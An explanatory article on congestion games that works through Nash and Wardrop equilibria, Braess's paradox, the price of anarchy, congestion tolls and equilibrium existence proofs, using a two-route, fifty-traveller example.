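# Nash and Wardrop equilibria in congestion games, and how the method of successive averages approaches them

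## What is a congestion game, and what counts as an equilibrium in it?

A congestion game is a game-theory model of people choosing among shared facilities that get worse as more people choose them. Road traffic is the standard example, and transport planners use these models to predict how drivers will spread over a network. They look for an equilibrium, a pattern of choices in which nobody can do better by switching alone. Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025) call this the key idea of their field in *Transportation Network Analysis*. A little algebra is enough to find the equilibrium for two roads, but for a city with thousands of streets planners compute it step by step, for example with the method of successive averages. They start from a guess, find which routes are best under the resulting congestion, and move half of the traffic there. They then repeat the process, moving a third,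 then a quarter, and so on.

Fifty travellers go from the same town to the same city every morning. Route A takes 10 + x minutes and Route B takes 20 + x, where x is the number of travellers on that route. If all fifty take Route A, they each need 60 minutes, but the first to switch to Route B would need only 21, so people switch. Once 30 travellers are on Route A and 20 on Route B, both routes take 40 minutes and no one gains by switching, because one more traveller on either route would raise its time to 41 minutes.

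### The parts of the game

The game's resources are the facilities that people compete for. On a road network, a resource is a link, a stretch of road between two junctions, and a route is the set of links that a traveller uses to get from one point to another. The load on a link is the amount of traffic on it, wherever that traffic is going. In the example each route is a single link, but *Network Models of Route Choice*, an introduction from Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, notes that in a real network one link can serve several routes, including routes between different pairs of places.

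Put a bridge at the start of both routes, for instance, and let it take 5 minutes plus a tenth of a minute for every traveller on it. All fifty must cross, so the bridge adds 10 minutes to either route, the split stays at 30 and 20, and everyone now needs 50 minutes. Then let ten more people cross the same bridge on their way somewhere else. The load on the bridge rises to 60, the crossing takes 11 minutes, and the fifty each lose a minute to strangers who share neither their route nor their destination. The general rule is that a route costs the sum of the costs of its links, each at its own load:

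cost of route r = sum, over the links e in r, of c_e(load on e)

where c_e is the cost function of link e. In the standard model the cost of a link depends on the load on that link alone, and everyone on the link pays the same. It matters how many others are there and not who they are.

Demand is the amount of traffic that has to get from one point to another, here 50. A flow is a division of this demand among the routes, written as a list such as x = (30, 20) whose entries are nonnegative and add up to the demand.

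Costs stay the same or rise as load increases. In *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, Wardrop (1952) plotted the speed of traffic in central London against the amount of traffic. On most streets, speed hardly changed until traffic reached a certain level and then dropped steadily, but on narrow streets it dropped from the start. The straight lines in the two-route example simplify curves like these.

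The same reasoning applies outside road traffic. Suppose the fifty want to swim, one beach is ten minutes away and another twenty, and each extra bather is as unwelcome as an extra minute in the car. The costs are again 10 + x and 20 + x, and again 30 people go to the near beach and 20 to the far one. Skippers choosing a fishing ground face the same problem. Their cost is the number of hours they spend reaching the ground and filling the hold, and filling the hold takes longer when more boats are there.

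Choosing a beach becomes choosing a route if we add an imaginary link from each beach to a common end point and treat the crowding on that beach as the link's cost. Every bather then travels between the same two points and chooses only a route. *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies in the Economics* (Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney, 2004) credits the mathematician Stella Dafermos with showing in 1976 that abstract networks of this sort can represent the choice of a destination and of a starting point.

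### Three kinds of agent

"Fifty travellers" can mean several different things, and the choice changes what an equilibrium is.

In a nonatomic game, the fifty is a continuous quantity of traffic, so a flow of 30.5 on one route is allowed. Each traveller is too small a part of the total to change any cost by switching routes. Theorists call this a continuum of agents. It suits a rush hour with thousands of cars, where one car more or less makes no measurable difference.

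An atomic game has finitely many players, each of noticeable size. It is unsplittable if each player must put everything on one route. Fifty drivers choosing between two routes are an example, since each adds a full minute to the travel time on the route they take and none can take both.

An atomic game is splittable when a player may divide its traffic among routes. A freight company, for example, can send some lorries one way and some another, and it wants to minimise its fleet's total travel time. Four such companies, each with 12.5 units of traffic, would also make up a demand of fifty.

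### Best response and the two equilibria

A player's best response is the choice with the lowest cost to that player, given what everyone else is doing. For a continuum of players, the best response is the flow that would result if everyone moved to the option with the lowest current cost. Traffic engineers call this flow the all-or-nothing assignment. With 25 travellers on each route, the costs are 35 and 45 minutes, so the best response to (25, 25) is (50, 0). If everyone did move, Route A would take 60 minutes. This best response is calculated from current costs, without allowing for how the move would change them.

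At (30, 20), by contrast, both routes take 40 minutes, so every way of dividing the fifty is a best response, including (30, 20) itself. An equilibrium can be defined as a division that is a best response to itself, and Nash (1950) defined it this way in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*. One list of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in it does as well as possible against the other players' strategies in the other list. An equilibrium point is a list that counters itself.

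A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no player can lower its own cost by changing only its own choice. For the fifty separate drivers, the split (30, 20) is a Nash equilibrium because anyone who switches routes goes from 40 minutes to 41. No other split is. At (31, 19) the routes take 41 and 39 minutes, and a driver who moves from Route A to Route B becomes the twentieth there and takes 40. At (29, 21) a driver on Route B can save a minute in the same way. Any 30 of the 50 drivers can be the ones on Route A, so there are about 47 trillion Nash equilibria, all with the same split.

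The four freight companies reach a different equilibrium. In their Nash equilibrium, each sends 7.25 units by Route A and 5.25 by Route B, so the loads are 29 and 21 and the journey times are 39 and 41 minutes. A company gains nothing by shifting a little more traffic to Route A, although that road is quicker, because each company is large enough to affect its own journey times. The shift saves two minutes on each unit moved, but it also slows the 7.25 units the company already has on Route A and speeds up only the 5.25 on Route B. The net loss on those units is exactly two minutes per unit moved, which cancels the saving.

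A Wardrop equilibrium is a flow in which every used route takes no longer than any other route between the same two points. The flow (30, 20) is a Wardrop equilibrium because both routes take 40 minutes. The companies' flow (29, 21) is not, because some traffic uses Route B, which takes 41 minutes, while Route A takes 39.

Wardrop also showed how to find the equilibrium for parallel routes by calculating how much traffic would produce each possible journey time t, then choosing the t that matches the demand. Here a time of t minutes means t − 10 travellers on Route A and t − 20 on Route B, or 2t − 30 in all, so a demand of 50 gives t = 40. This formula holds only when both routes are in use. With a demand of eight, everyone takes Route A in 18 minutes and Route B stays empty because it would take 20, which is also a Wardrop equilibrium.

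Wardrop's wording was slightly stricter and required the used routes to take *less* time than any unused one. With a demand of exactly ten, Route A takes 20 minutes and the empty Route B also takes 20, so no equilibrium exists under the strict wording. Replacing "less than" with "no more than" fixes this.

The two equilibria require players to know different things. A Wardrop traveller is too small to affect journey times, so needs to know only the present time on each route, and at equilibrium compares 40 minutes with 40. One of fifty separate drivers must allow for their own effect on traffic and compares 40 with 41, which requires some idea of how much one more car would slow the other road. Nash gave two accounts of how players come to know such things in his doctoral dissertation, and the economist Jörgen Weibull sets them out in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (1994), by Kuhn,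 Harsanyi and colleagues. In the account that became standard, rational players who know the full structure of the game play it once. Nash called this "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation". In the other, which he called mass action, large populations play the game repeatedly, and participants need not understand the whole game as long as they "accumulate empirical information" on how well each option does. Mass action fits commuters much better, though a commuter learns more about the road taken that morning than about the other one.

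### Where the ideas came from

The two-road problem is older than either definition. Boyce and colleagues find it in an 1841 work by Kohl and again in the first edition of Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Pigou imagined two roads between the same two points and wrote that traffic, left to itself, would spread until "the trouble involved in driving a 'representative' cart" was equal on both. He added that a tax on one of the roads could then improve matters. Economists often cite the passage as the origin of the congestion charge. McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, reprints it in full and argues that Pigou instead meant it to illustrate a claim that competitive industries with diminishing returns produce too much. Frank Knight refuted the claim in 1924, and Pigou dropped the roads from the second edition. Transport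 economists took up the example again in the 1950s. McDonald suggests this may be because a widely used collection of readings had just reprinted Knight's article.

Nash's January 1950 paper does not discuss roads, but it proves that every game with finitely many players and strategies has an equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities.

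Two years later Wardrop presented a long paper on traffic to a meeting of British road engineers, most of it about speeds, overtaking and signals. A few pages deal with route choice and offer two criteria. Under the first, "the journey times on all the routes actually used are equal", and a single vehicle would take longer on any unused route. Under the second, "the average journey time is a minimum". Wardrop thought the second more efficient but the first more likely in practice, since traffic might well settle where "no driver can reduce his journey time by choosing a new route". That condition is very nearly Nash's definition, but the paper's reference list includes neither Nash nor Pigou. Wardrop acknowledged that drivers also care about comfort and the state of the road, but left both out as too difficult to allow for. The analysis covers a handful of parallel routes. In one short paragraph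 on networks, Wardrop proposes the same two criteria and warns that the theory becomes very complicated.

Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955), three researchers at the Cowles Commission in Chicago, developed the theory for networks in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, a RAND report that Yale University Press published as a book in 1956. They described an equilibrium as traffic conditions that "call forth the demand that will sustain the flows that create these conditions". Demand depends on those conditions, so if the roads are slow enough, some people stay at home. Boyce and colleagues credit the book with the first rigorous formulation of Wardrop's equal-times criterion, as the solution of an optimisation problem. Reviewers at the time missed this, and researchers in the field took little notice for more than a decade. Charnes and Cooper, working independently, pointed out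 in 1958 that equilibrium in a traffic network is related to Nash equilibrium.

The model with finitely many players, each choosing a set of resources, came last. *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria* (Rosenthal, 1973) described what are now called congestion games and proved that each has at least one Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning that no player randomises. The proof uses a potential, a single function of everyone's choices that changes by exactly as much as a player's own cost when that player switches. Nash's theorem also guarantees an equilibrium, but it may be mixed. The fifty drivers have a mixed equilibrium too, in which each takes Route A with probability 59/98, about 0.6, and expects a journey of 40.5 minutes on either road. That is half a minute longer than when 30 drivers take Route A and 20 take the other road, because on some mornings too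 many drivers choose the same road.

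## Why does everyone end up with the same cost, and is that a good outcome?

By definition, all the routes in use between two points at a Wardrop equilibrium take the same time. The definition does not explain why travellers who care only about their own journeys should end up in such a flow, so Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, start from what travellers would do. They call a flow an equilibrium if no group of any size can shorten its travel time by switching from one route to another between the same two points. A short proof then shows that all the routes in use between those points take the same time.

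Suppose some traffic uses route P although route Q has a lower cost, by an amount g. Moving a group from P to Q slows Q down, but costs are continuous, meaning that a small change in load changes the cost only slightly, so a small enough group raises Q's cost by less than g. That group then has a lower cost than it had on P, so the original flow was not an equilibrium. For example, when the fifty travellers divide evenly, Route B is ten minutes slower than Route A. A group of δ travellers who switch to Route A slows it by δ minutes, so any group smaller than ten gains. With 30 on Route A and 20 on Route B, even the smallest group would lose by switching.

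The converse also holds. Suppose every used route has the lowest cost, and a group moves from P to Q. Links on both routes keep the same load, and the rest of Q gets busier. Costs never fall as load rises, so Q costs at least as much as before, and the group gains nothing. Graf and Harks (2022), in *Side-Constrained Dynamic Traffic Equilibria*, credit this equivalence to a 1969 paper by Dafermos and Sparrow.

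The result fits into one line of algebra. Write λ for the lowest cost of any route between the two points, x_r for the flow on route r and c_r for its cost. At equilibrium, every route r satisfies

x_r ≥ 0,  c_r − λ ≥ 0,  x_r · (c_r − λ) = 0

The product can be zero only if one of its factors is, so either nobody uses the route or its cost is exactly λ. Mathematicians call this a complementarity condition. With fifty travellers, λ is 40 minutes and both routes take that long. With eight travellers, λ is 18 minutes, and Route B has a gap of 2 minutes, so nobody uses it. Every trip takes λ minutes, so the total travel time is λ times the demand, or 2,000 minutes for the fifty travellers.

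### Choosing a place instead of a route

Ecologists arrived at the same condition by asking how animals spread over good and bad habitats. Fretwell and Lucas (1969), in *On territorial behavior and other factors influencing habitat distribution in birds*, called their answer the ideal free distribution. The birds are "ideal" because they know the quality of every patch, and "free" because they can settle anywhere without penalty. Each patch has a basic suitability, which might stand for food or breeding success, and its suitability falls as more birds move in.

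Suppose one patch has a suitability of 90 − x and a poorer one 80 − x, where x is the number of birds already there. The first ten birds all settle in the richer patch, which lowers its suitability to 80. Later arrivals then divide evenly between the two patches, so fifty birds end up as 30 and 20, with a suitability of 60 in both. An ecologist who measured only how well fed the birds were would conclude that the patches were equally good, because the difference in quality shows up in the number of birds instead.

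Křivan, Cressman and Schneider (2008), in *The ideal free distribution*, show that the ideal free distribution is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which each animal picks a patch. They also distinguish it from a narrower rule that Geoffrey Parker derived in 1978. If food arrives in each patch at a constant rate and the animals eat it at once, each animal's share is the rate divided by the number of animals present. Shares are then equal when the number of animals in each patch is proportional to its food rate, so a feeder that drops food twice as fast attracts twice as many fish. Biologists have often treated this matching rule as if it were the ideal free distribution, and have applied it to places where uneaten food accumulates and Parker's assumptions do not hold.

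### When costs stay unequal

At equilibrium, costs are equal only among travellers with the same starting point and destination. Each pair of end points has its own common cost λ, which can be higher for a long trip than for a short one. *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (Wang, Shao and Wu, 2026) defines the equilibrium this way.

People also differ in how much they would pay to save a minute. Suppose Route A has a £2 toll, and half of the fifty travellers value a minute at 50p while the other half value it at 10p. The toll is then equivalent to four minutes for the first group and twenty for the second. Everyone in the first group takes Route A, in 35 minutes, and everyone in the second takes Route B, in 45. Someone in the first group who switched to Route B would save £2 but spend ten more minutes travelling, which they value at £5. Someone in the second group who switched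 to Route A would save ten minutes, which they value at only £1, and pay the £2 toll. Nobody switches, so the ten-minute gap persists. A preference for the scenery on one road would have the same effect. The complementarity condition still holds for each group separately when time and money are added together, but it no longer makes the travel times equal.

Capacity limits break the continuity that the proof relies on. Suppose Route B runs through a tunnel that admits at most 15 travellers. The other 35 take Route A and need 45 minutes, while those on Route B need 35. Everyone on Route A would like to switch, but the tunnel is full, so the cost of Route B is effectively infinite for the next traveller. A toll worth ten minutes, or a ten-minute queue at the tunnel, makes the two routes equal again. Graf and Harks describe this as a standard interpretation, in which the capacity limit has a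 price and adding that price to the travel time turns the capacity-limited equilibrium into an ordinary one.

Even the definition of equilibrium is disputed here. One proposal ignores full routes and requires only that no used route cost more than a route with room to spare. If both roads begin after a bridge that holds exactly fifty travellers, and fifty travel, every route is full because it includes the bridge. Any split of the travellers is then an equilibrium under this definition, even one in which all fifty spend 70 minutes on Route B while Route A is empty and would take 10. In 1994 Bernstein and Smith proposed testing instead whether an arbitrarily small group could gain by switching. Travellers who switch roads keep their places on the bridge, so the full bridge doesn't stop them, and the split of 30 and 20 is again the only equilibrium.

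Costs can also stay unequal when each player is large enough to affect them. The four freight companies settle at 39 and 41 minutes, and 51 drivers cannot split so that both roads take the same time. Random errors of judgement and the cost of moving can have the same effect. An animal stays where it is if changing patches would cost it more than it would gain. In *Mean Field Games and Ideal Free Distribution*, Cantrell, Cosner and colleagues (2025) modelled a large population whose members drift at random and bear a cost for moving. They proved that the population approaches the ideal free distribution as that cost shrinks to zero.

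The last exception arises when people cannot enter freely. Archaeologists use the ideal free distribution to explain how early human groups spread over a region, and *The economics of early inequality* contrasts it with the "ideal despotic distribution", in which the first arrivals can defend the best sites. The suitability of those sites then does not fall as the region fills up, and latecomers must settle for worse ones. Equal outcomes thus depend on open access at least as much as on good information.

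### Equal is not the same as best

At the equilibrium of the two-route example the fifty spend 2,000 minutes on the road between them. With x travellers on Route A the total is

x(10 + x) + (50 − x)(70 − x) = 2x² − 110x + 3,500

which is smallest at x = 27.5. With 27.5 travellers on Route A and 22.5 on Route B the journeys take 37.5 and 42.5 minutes, and the total is 1,987.5. The saving is a quarter of a minute per person. It comes at the expense of fairness, because some people must take a road that they know to be five minutes slower, and any of them could gain by switching.

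The equilibrium misses this because a traveller counts only their own journey. Someone on Route A spends 40 minutes there but also delays 30 people by a minute each, so their presence adds 70 minutes to the total. On Route B the same sum is 40 plus 20. The total falls as long as someone moves from the road with the higher sum to the road with the lower one, and at 27.5 and 22.5 both sums are 65. In general the full cost of one more traveller on a link with load x is

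c(x) + x · c′(x)

where c′ is the slope of the cost function. Economists call it the marginal cost. If total cost on each link curves upwards, the best flow satisfies exactly the equilibrium condition with marginal costs in place of ordinary ones. Roughgarden (2007), in *Routing Games*, credits this observation to the book by Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten.

Křivan and colleagues warn ecologists against the same confusion between what each animal does and what would be best for the average animal. In one of their examples, two patches have suitabilities 1 − x/20 and 2(1 − x/10), where x is the number of animals in the patch. Twenty animals settle with 12 in the first patch and 8 in the second, and each gets 0.4. A split of 14 and 6 would raise the average to 0.45, but animals in the first patch would get 0.3 and those in the second 0.8, so some would start moving to the second.

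The loss is much bigger in Pigou's example of two roads. In the modern version, one road always takes an hour, and the other takes x hours, where x is the fraction of the traffic that uses it. The variable road never takes more than an hour, so everyone uses it and every trip takes an hour. If half the traffic used the fixed road instead, those trips would still take an hour, but the other half would take 30 minutes. The average would drop to 45 minutes and nobody would be worse off. But this split would not last, because each person on the fixed road could save almost half an hour by switching.

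### Braess's network

In Pigou's example, the travellers waste an existing road. In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess found a network in which adding a road slows everyone down.

Suppose 4,000 drivers want to get from Start to End through either town A or town B. The road from Start to A takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it, and the road from A to End always takes 45 minutes. The road from Start to B always takes 45 minutes, and the road from B to End takes T/100 minutes. The drivers split evenly, and each needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

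Now the authorities build a road from A to B with a travel time of practically zero. A driver can get from Start to B through A in at most 40 minutes, even if all 4,000 drivers go that way, compared with 45 on the direct road. Getting from A to End by the new road also takes at most 40 minutes, compared with 45 on the direct road. Each driver therefore saves time by choosing Start–A–B–End, whatever the others do. When everyone does so, the journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who left the shortcut would take 85 minutes, so this is also an equilibrium with equal costs for all, but the journey is fifteen minutes longer than before.

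The road could lower the average travel time if only 500 drivers took it and the rest divided evenly between the two old routes. The 500 would need 45 minutes and the others 67.5, for an average of 64.7, a little less than before the road existed. But more self-interested drivers would then switch to the road because it would be faster for them.

Igal Milchtaich has shown that the paradox needs a network with such a cross-link. It cannot happen between two points if the network consists only of pieces joined end to end or side by side, like the two-route example with a bridge in front. The paradox also occurs outside traffic. Roughgarden and Tardos describe a device that Cohen and Horowitz proposed in 1991, in which a weight hangs from two springs, one below the other, joined by a short string. Two longer strings hang slack, one from the support to the top of the lower spring and the other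 from the bottom of the upper spring to the weight. Cutting the short string makes the weight rise, because each spring had been carrying the whole weight and now they hang side by side and each carries half. Force corresponds to traffic, length to travel time, and cutting the string to closing the shortcut.

### How much worse than the best

The price of anarchy is the total cost at equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. If a game has several equilibria, the definition uses the one with the highest total cost. The price of anarchy is 4/3 in Pigou's example, about 1.24 in the Braess network with 4,000 drivers, and 1.006 for the fifty travellers. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that with a continuum of travellers and straight-line costs ax + b, where a and b are not negative, the price of anarchy never exceeds 4/3 on any network, with any number of starting points and destinations.

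For the proof, write f for the equilibrium load on a link and g for its load under any other way of serving the same demand. First freeze every link's cost at its equilibrium value. All travellers are already on the cheapest routes at those costs, so rearranging them cannot lower the bill:

sum of c(f) · f ≤ sum of c(f) · g

The sums run over all links. Roughgarden credits this inequality to a 1979 paper by Smith. The right-hand side prices the flow g at the wrong costs, c(f) instead of c(g). On each link the error is a(f − g)g, because c(f) − c(g) = a(f − g). The numbers f − g and g add up to f, and the product of two numbers with a given sum is largest when they are equal, so (f − g)g is at most f²/4. The error is therefore at most af²/4, and this is no more than a quarter of c(f) · f, the equilibrium cost of the link. Adding up over the links gives

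equilibrium cost ≤ cost of g + ¼ · equilibrium cost

Subtracting the last term from both sides shows that the cost of the equilibrium is at most 4/3 that of g, even if g is the best flow. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the network, which is why two roads are enough for the worst case. In Pigou's example, every step holds with equality. For the fifty travellers, the error is only 12.5 minutes, compared with the 500 the proof would allow.

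Without the restriction to straight lines, equilibrium can be much worse than the best routing. If the time on Pigou's variable road is x⁴ hours instead of x, the price of anarchy is 2.15, and with x¹⁰ it is 3.5. It grows without limit as the power rises, because such a road takes almost no time until nearly all the traffic is on it, so a planner could keep it fast by diverting only a few cars. Roughgarden and Tardos found a guarantee that still holds for any continuous costs that never fall with load. The total cost at equilibrium is at most that of the best possible routing of twice as much traffic. Roughgarden concludes that in networks with a common kind of queueing delay, doubling the capacity of every link does at least as well as perfect central control of the old network.

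Worst cases say little about ordinary days. Wang and colleagues summarise studies of real networks, in which the price of anarchy stays far below the theoretical limits and returns to one when traffic is very heavy. Theorists have since proved, under general assumptions, that it approaches one in both light and heavy traffic. The two-route example behaves in this way as the demand changes:

| Travellers | Total minutes at equilibrium | Lowest possible total | Ratio |
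|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 | 75 | 1 |
| 10 | 200 | 187.5 | 1.067 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 1,987.5 | 1.006 |
| 500 | 132,500 | 132,487.5 | 1.0001 |

With five travellers or fewer, it is best for everyone to take Route A anyway, so no time is wasted. From ten upwards, the waste is always 12.5 minutes, which soon becomes negligible beside the total. The ratio peaks at ten, when Route B is about to come into use. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that with one starting point, one destination and straight-line costs, the worst ratio always occurs at a demand where the set of best routes changes.

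The bound is higher when each driver must take a single route. With straight-line costs it is 5/2 for players of equal size and about 2.62 if their sizes may differ. The example that reaches 5/2 has four drivers and three towns, U, V and W. Two drivers start at U, one bound for V and the other for W. A third goes from V to W and a fourth from W to V. The roads from U to V, from U to W, and in each direction between V and W each take as many minutes as they have drivers, and the roads back to U take no time. If everyone drives directly, each needs one minute and the total is four. If everyone instead goes by way of the third town, the two drivers who start at U need three minutes each, the other two need two minutes each, and the total is ten. This is also an equilibrium, because no driver would save time by switching to the direct road. A driver from U would be the third car on it and would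 still need three minutes, and either of the others would be the second car and would still need two.

So all four drivers are indifferent between their current choice and the one that would be best for everyone. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, proved that in any game that reaches the worst possible ratio for its class, each player would lose nothing by switching alone to the choice they would make in the best arrangement. An equilibrium in which the players strongly prefer what they are doing must therefore be fairly efficient. The figure of 5/2 is less alarming as a result, since a very small incentive would be enough to move a player away from such an inefficient equilibrium.

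Larger players sometimes do better than small ones. The four freight companies spend 1,992 minutes in total, eight fewer than a continuum of travellers, because each considers the delay it causes its own lorries. A single company with all fifty units of traffic would choose the best flow, since all the delay would fall on its own lorries. But larger players do not do better on every network. Roughgarden reports that researchers believed companies that can divide their traffic would never do worse than the limits for a continuum, until Cominetti, Correa and Stier Moses found counterexamples in 2006.

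### Charging for the delay

Travellers ignore the delay they cause to others, and the obvious remedy is to charge them for it. The marginal-cost toll on a link is x · c′(x), where x is the link's load in the best flow. A traveller's time plus the toll then equals the link's marginal cost. The best flow equalises marginal costs on all the routes in use, so with these tolls it is an equilibrium.

In the example with fifty travellers, both slopes are 1, so the tolls are worth 27.5 minutes on Route A and 22.5 on Route B, and time plus toll comes to 65 minutes on either road. Since all fifty have to travel, only the difference between the tolls matters, and a toll worth 5 minutes on Route A alone has the same effect. In the Braess network, a toll worth 22.5 minutes on each of the two congestible stretches brings time plus toll to 90 minutes on all three routes, with 500 drivers on the shortcut.

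Whether the toll leaves travellers better off depends on what happens to the revenue. With a toll of 5 on Route A, each traveller's time and toll together are equivalent to 42.5 minutes, up from 40 without the toll. The toll raises the equivalent of 137.5 minutes, or 2.75 per person, so if the authorities return it in equal shares, the average traveller gains a quarter of a minute. If they don't, all fifty are worse off, even though traffic flows better. In Pigou's example, the toll on the variable road is equivalent to half an hour and each traveller's total stays at one hour, so all the revenue is a net gain.

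The theorem assumes that the authorities know the best flow and the slope of each cost function, that everyone values time equally, and that there is a continuum of drivers. If each of the four drivers in the three-town example is charged exactly the delay they cause the others, the arrangement with direct journeys is still an equilibrium, but so is the bad one. In the bad equilibrium, a driver from U spends three minutes and pays a toll of one, and would spend three minutes and pay a toll of two on the direct road. Hill and colleagues note that when players are discrete, the best tolls within a given class improve the worst case, but the equilibria can still be far from optimal.

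## When does an equilibrium of continuous flows exist, and is it the only one?

With two roads, we can prove that an equilibrium exists by solving one equation for it. In a city, a driver may have thousands of possible routes, and nobody knows beforehand which of them will carry traffic, so existence needs a general argument. Planners rank road projects by the equilibrium each would produce, and Boyles and colleagues point out that planners would not know what to do if a project led to no equilibrium or to several. With continuous flows, an equilibrium exists whenever costs are continuous. If the cost of each link also rises strictly with its own load, each link carries the same load in every equilibrium.

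### The Beckmann potential

Suppose that the cost of each link is continuous and depends only on that link's load. Economists call such costs separable. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten attached a single number to every flow, which later writers named the Beckmann potential:

Φ(x) = sum, over the links e, of the area under the cost curve c_e from 0 to x_e

Here x_e is the load on link e. The potential is what total travel time would be if travellers joined the road one after another and each kept the travel time that applied on joining. For the 30 travellers on Route A, these times rise from 10 minutes to 40 and add up to 750. For the 20 on Route B they add up to 600, so the potential at (30, 20) is 1,350. The fifty actually spend 2,000 minutes on the road, because each newcomer also slows down those who joined earlier, which the potential leaves out. With x travellers on Route A, the potential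 is x² − 60x + 2,250, which is smallest at x = 30, whereas total travel time is smallest at x = 27.5.

The existence proof starts from a small group of δ travellers who switch from route P to route Q. Links that lie on both routes keep their load. On the links that only P uses, the load falls by δ and the area under each cost curve shrinks by about δ times the cost. On the links that only Q uses, the area grows in the same way. The potential therefore changes by about

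δ · (cost of Q − cost of P)

and the smaller the group, the better the approximation. In the two-route example the slope of the potential is 2x − 60, which is exactly the cost of Route A, 10 + x, minus the cost of Route B, 70 − x.

If a flow minimizes the potential, switching traffic from route P to route Q cannot lower it. So if P carries any traffic, Q must cost at least as much as P. This holds for every pair of routes between the same two points, so the flow satisfies Wardrop's condition.

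We still need to show that the potential has a smallest value, because not every function does. For positive x, 1/x gets closer to zero as x grows but never reaches it. The set of feasible flows is bounded, since no route can carry more than the whole demand, and the limit of a sequence of feasible flows is itself feasible. Such a set is compact, and a continuous function on a compact set always reaches its minimum. So some feasible flow has the smallest potential, and that flow is an equilibrium.

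This argument does not require costs to rise with load. Correa and Stier-Moses (2010), in *Wardrop Equilibria*, note that a flow with the smallest potential is an equilibrium even where costs fall with use, though there may be other equilibria. If no cost falls as load rises, the potential is convex, so its graph curves upwards like a bowl, or is flat in places, and has no separate dips. Every equilibrium then also minimises the potential, and a computer can look for one with standard methods for convex functions.

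Readers often find the function odd because no player is trying to minimise it. Boyles and colleagues derive it by working backwards from the property they need, which is that its derivative with respect to the flow on a route equals the cost of that route. Integrating link by link gives such a function, because each link cost depends on only one load. Integrating the route costs directly does not, because a route's cost also depends on traffic from other routes that share its links. They compare the function to potential energy in physics, with each route repelling travellers with a force equal to its travel time and traffic moving to lower energy until no switch can reduce it further. They note that this is only an analogy, since no real force pushes drivers.

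The potential also helps explain what happens in Braess's network. A new road adds possible flows and removes none, so the minimum of the potential cannot rise. When the shortcut opens for the 4,000 drivers, this minimum falls from 220,000 to 160,000, but total travel time, which is a different function, rises from 260,000 to 320,000 minutes.

### When traffic on one road slows another

Separable costs leave out interactions between traffic streams that are common in towns. Oncoming cars delay each other on a narrow two-way street. *The existence, uniqueness and stability of traffic equilibria* (Smith, 1979) is motivated by junctions, where the delay on one road usually depends on the traffic on the road it meets.

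Suppose the two routes of the example merge outside the city and Route A has priority. Each traveller on Route A then also delays everyone on Route B by half a minute. The travel times in minutes are 10 + x_A on Route A and 20 + x_B + x_A/2 on Route B. The equilibrium moves to 40 travellers on Route A and 10 on Route B, and every trip takes 50 minutes.

The method for constructing the potential fails here because the result depends on the order in which we fill the routes. If we fill Route A first and then Route B, the areas under the cost curves add up to 1,650. If we fill Route B first, they add up to 1,450, because the first ten travellers on Route B meet no priority traffic yet. *A fresh look at symmetric traffic assignment and algorithm convergence* (Patil, 2023) explains that the order doesn't matter when the delays are symmetric, meaning that one more car on either road delays the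 other road by the same amount. With only two routes and a fixed demand, we could still construct a potential by adding up cost differences along the single line of possible flows. In general, this doesn't work for larger networks with asymmetric delays.

A different description of equilibrium survives. A flow x is an equilibrium exactly when

sum, over the routes r, of c_r(x) · (z_r − x_r) ≥ 0 for every feasible flow z

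The left side is the change in total cost if we hold all route costs at their values under x and rearrange the travellers from x to z. The proof of the 4/3 bound used this inequality and showed why every equilibrium satisfies it. Conversely, if some traffic uses a route that costs g more than another, moving δ of it to the lower-cost route changes this total by −δg, and the inequality fails. A condition of this form is called a variational inequality. In the priority example, the flow (30, 20) has costs of 40 and 55 minutes. Sending everyone by Route A would reduce the total at those costs by 300 minutes, so (30, 20) is not an equilibrium. At the equilibrium (40, 10), every rearrangement leaves the total at 2,500 minutes.

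Patil credits Smith with first using this inequality for interacting links and with proving that continuous costs are enough for an equilibrium to exist. Stella Dafermos also proved existence a year later, in *Traffic Equilibrium and Variational Inequalities*.

A theorem of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer turns the inequality into an existence proof. The steps, as Boyles and colleagues give them, are these:

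1. Take any feasible flow x and subtract from the traffic on each route the cost of that route. The result, x − c(x), is usually not feasible, because its entries no longer add up to the demand.
2. Replace it with the nearest feasible flow and call this F(x). Expensive routes have lost traffic to cheap ones.
3. If F(x) = x, the push of the costs moves the flow nowhere. Geometrically, that push makes a right or obtuse angle with every direction in which the flow could change, and written out in symbols this is the variational inequality. So x is an equilibrium.
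4. F is continuous, because the costs are, and because the nearest point of a convex set shifts only slightly when the starting point does. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, as the feasible flows do.
5. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a continuous map of a compact convex set into itself leaves at least one point where it is.

In the priority example, the procedure maps a load of x on Route A to a new load of 30 + x/4. It raises a load of 0 to 30 and lowers a load of 50, which is all the travellers, to 42.5. Because the new load changes continuously with x, the old and new loads must be equal somewhere in between, and they are equal at x = 40. Brouwer's theorem extends this argument to any number of routes.

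Another proof uses the best response directly. When both routes have the same cost, every division of the traffic is a best response, so the best response is a set of flows and Brouwer's theorem does not apply. Shizuo Kakutani extended the theorem to maps that assign a set to each point. At least one point belongs to its own set if the sets are convex and nonempty and the map has a closed graph. Here, a closed graph means that if a sequence of flows approaches x and their best responses approach y, then y is a best response to x.

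The best-response map satisfies all these conditions. Some route always has the lowest cost, so the set of best responses is never empty. A mixture of two flows that use only lowest-cost routes also uses only lowest-cost routes, so the set is convex. If one route costs strictly more than another at x, then by continuity it also does at all flows near x. Best responses to those nearby flows put no traffic on the costlier route, so neither does any limit of them as the flows approach x. Some flow is therefore a best response to itself, which makes it an equilibrium. Nash's 1950 proof for finitely many players used the same theorem.

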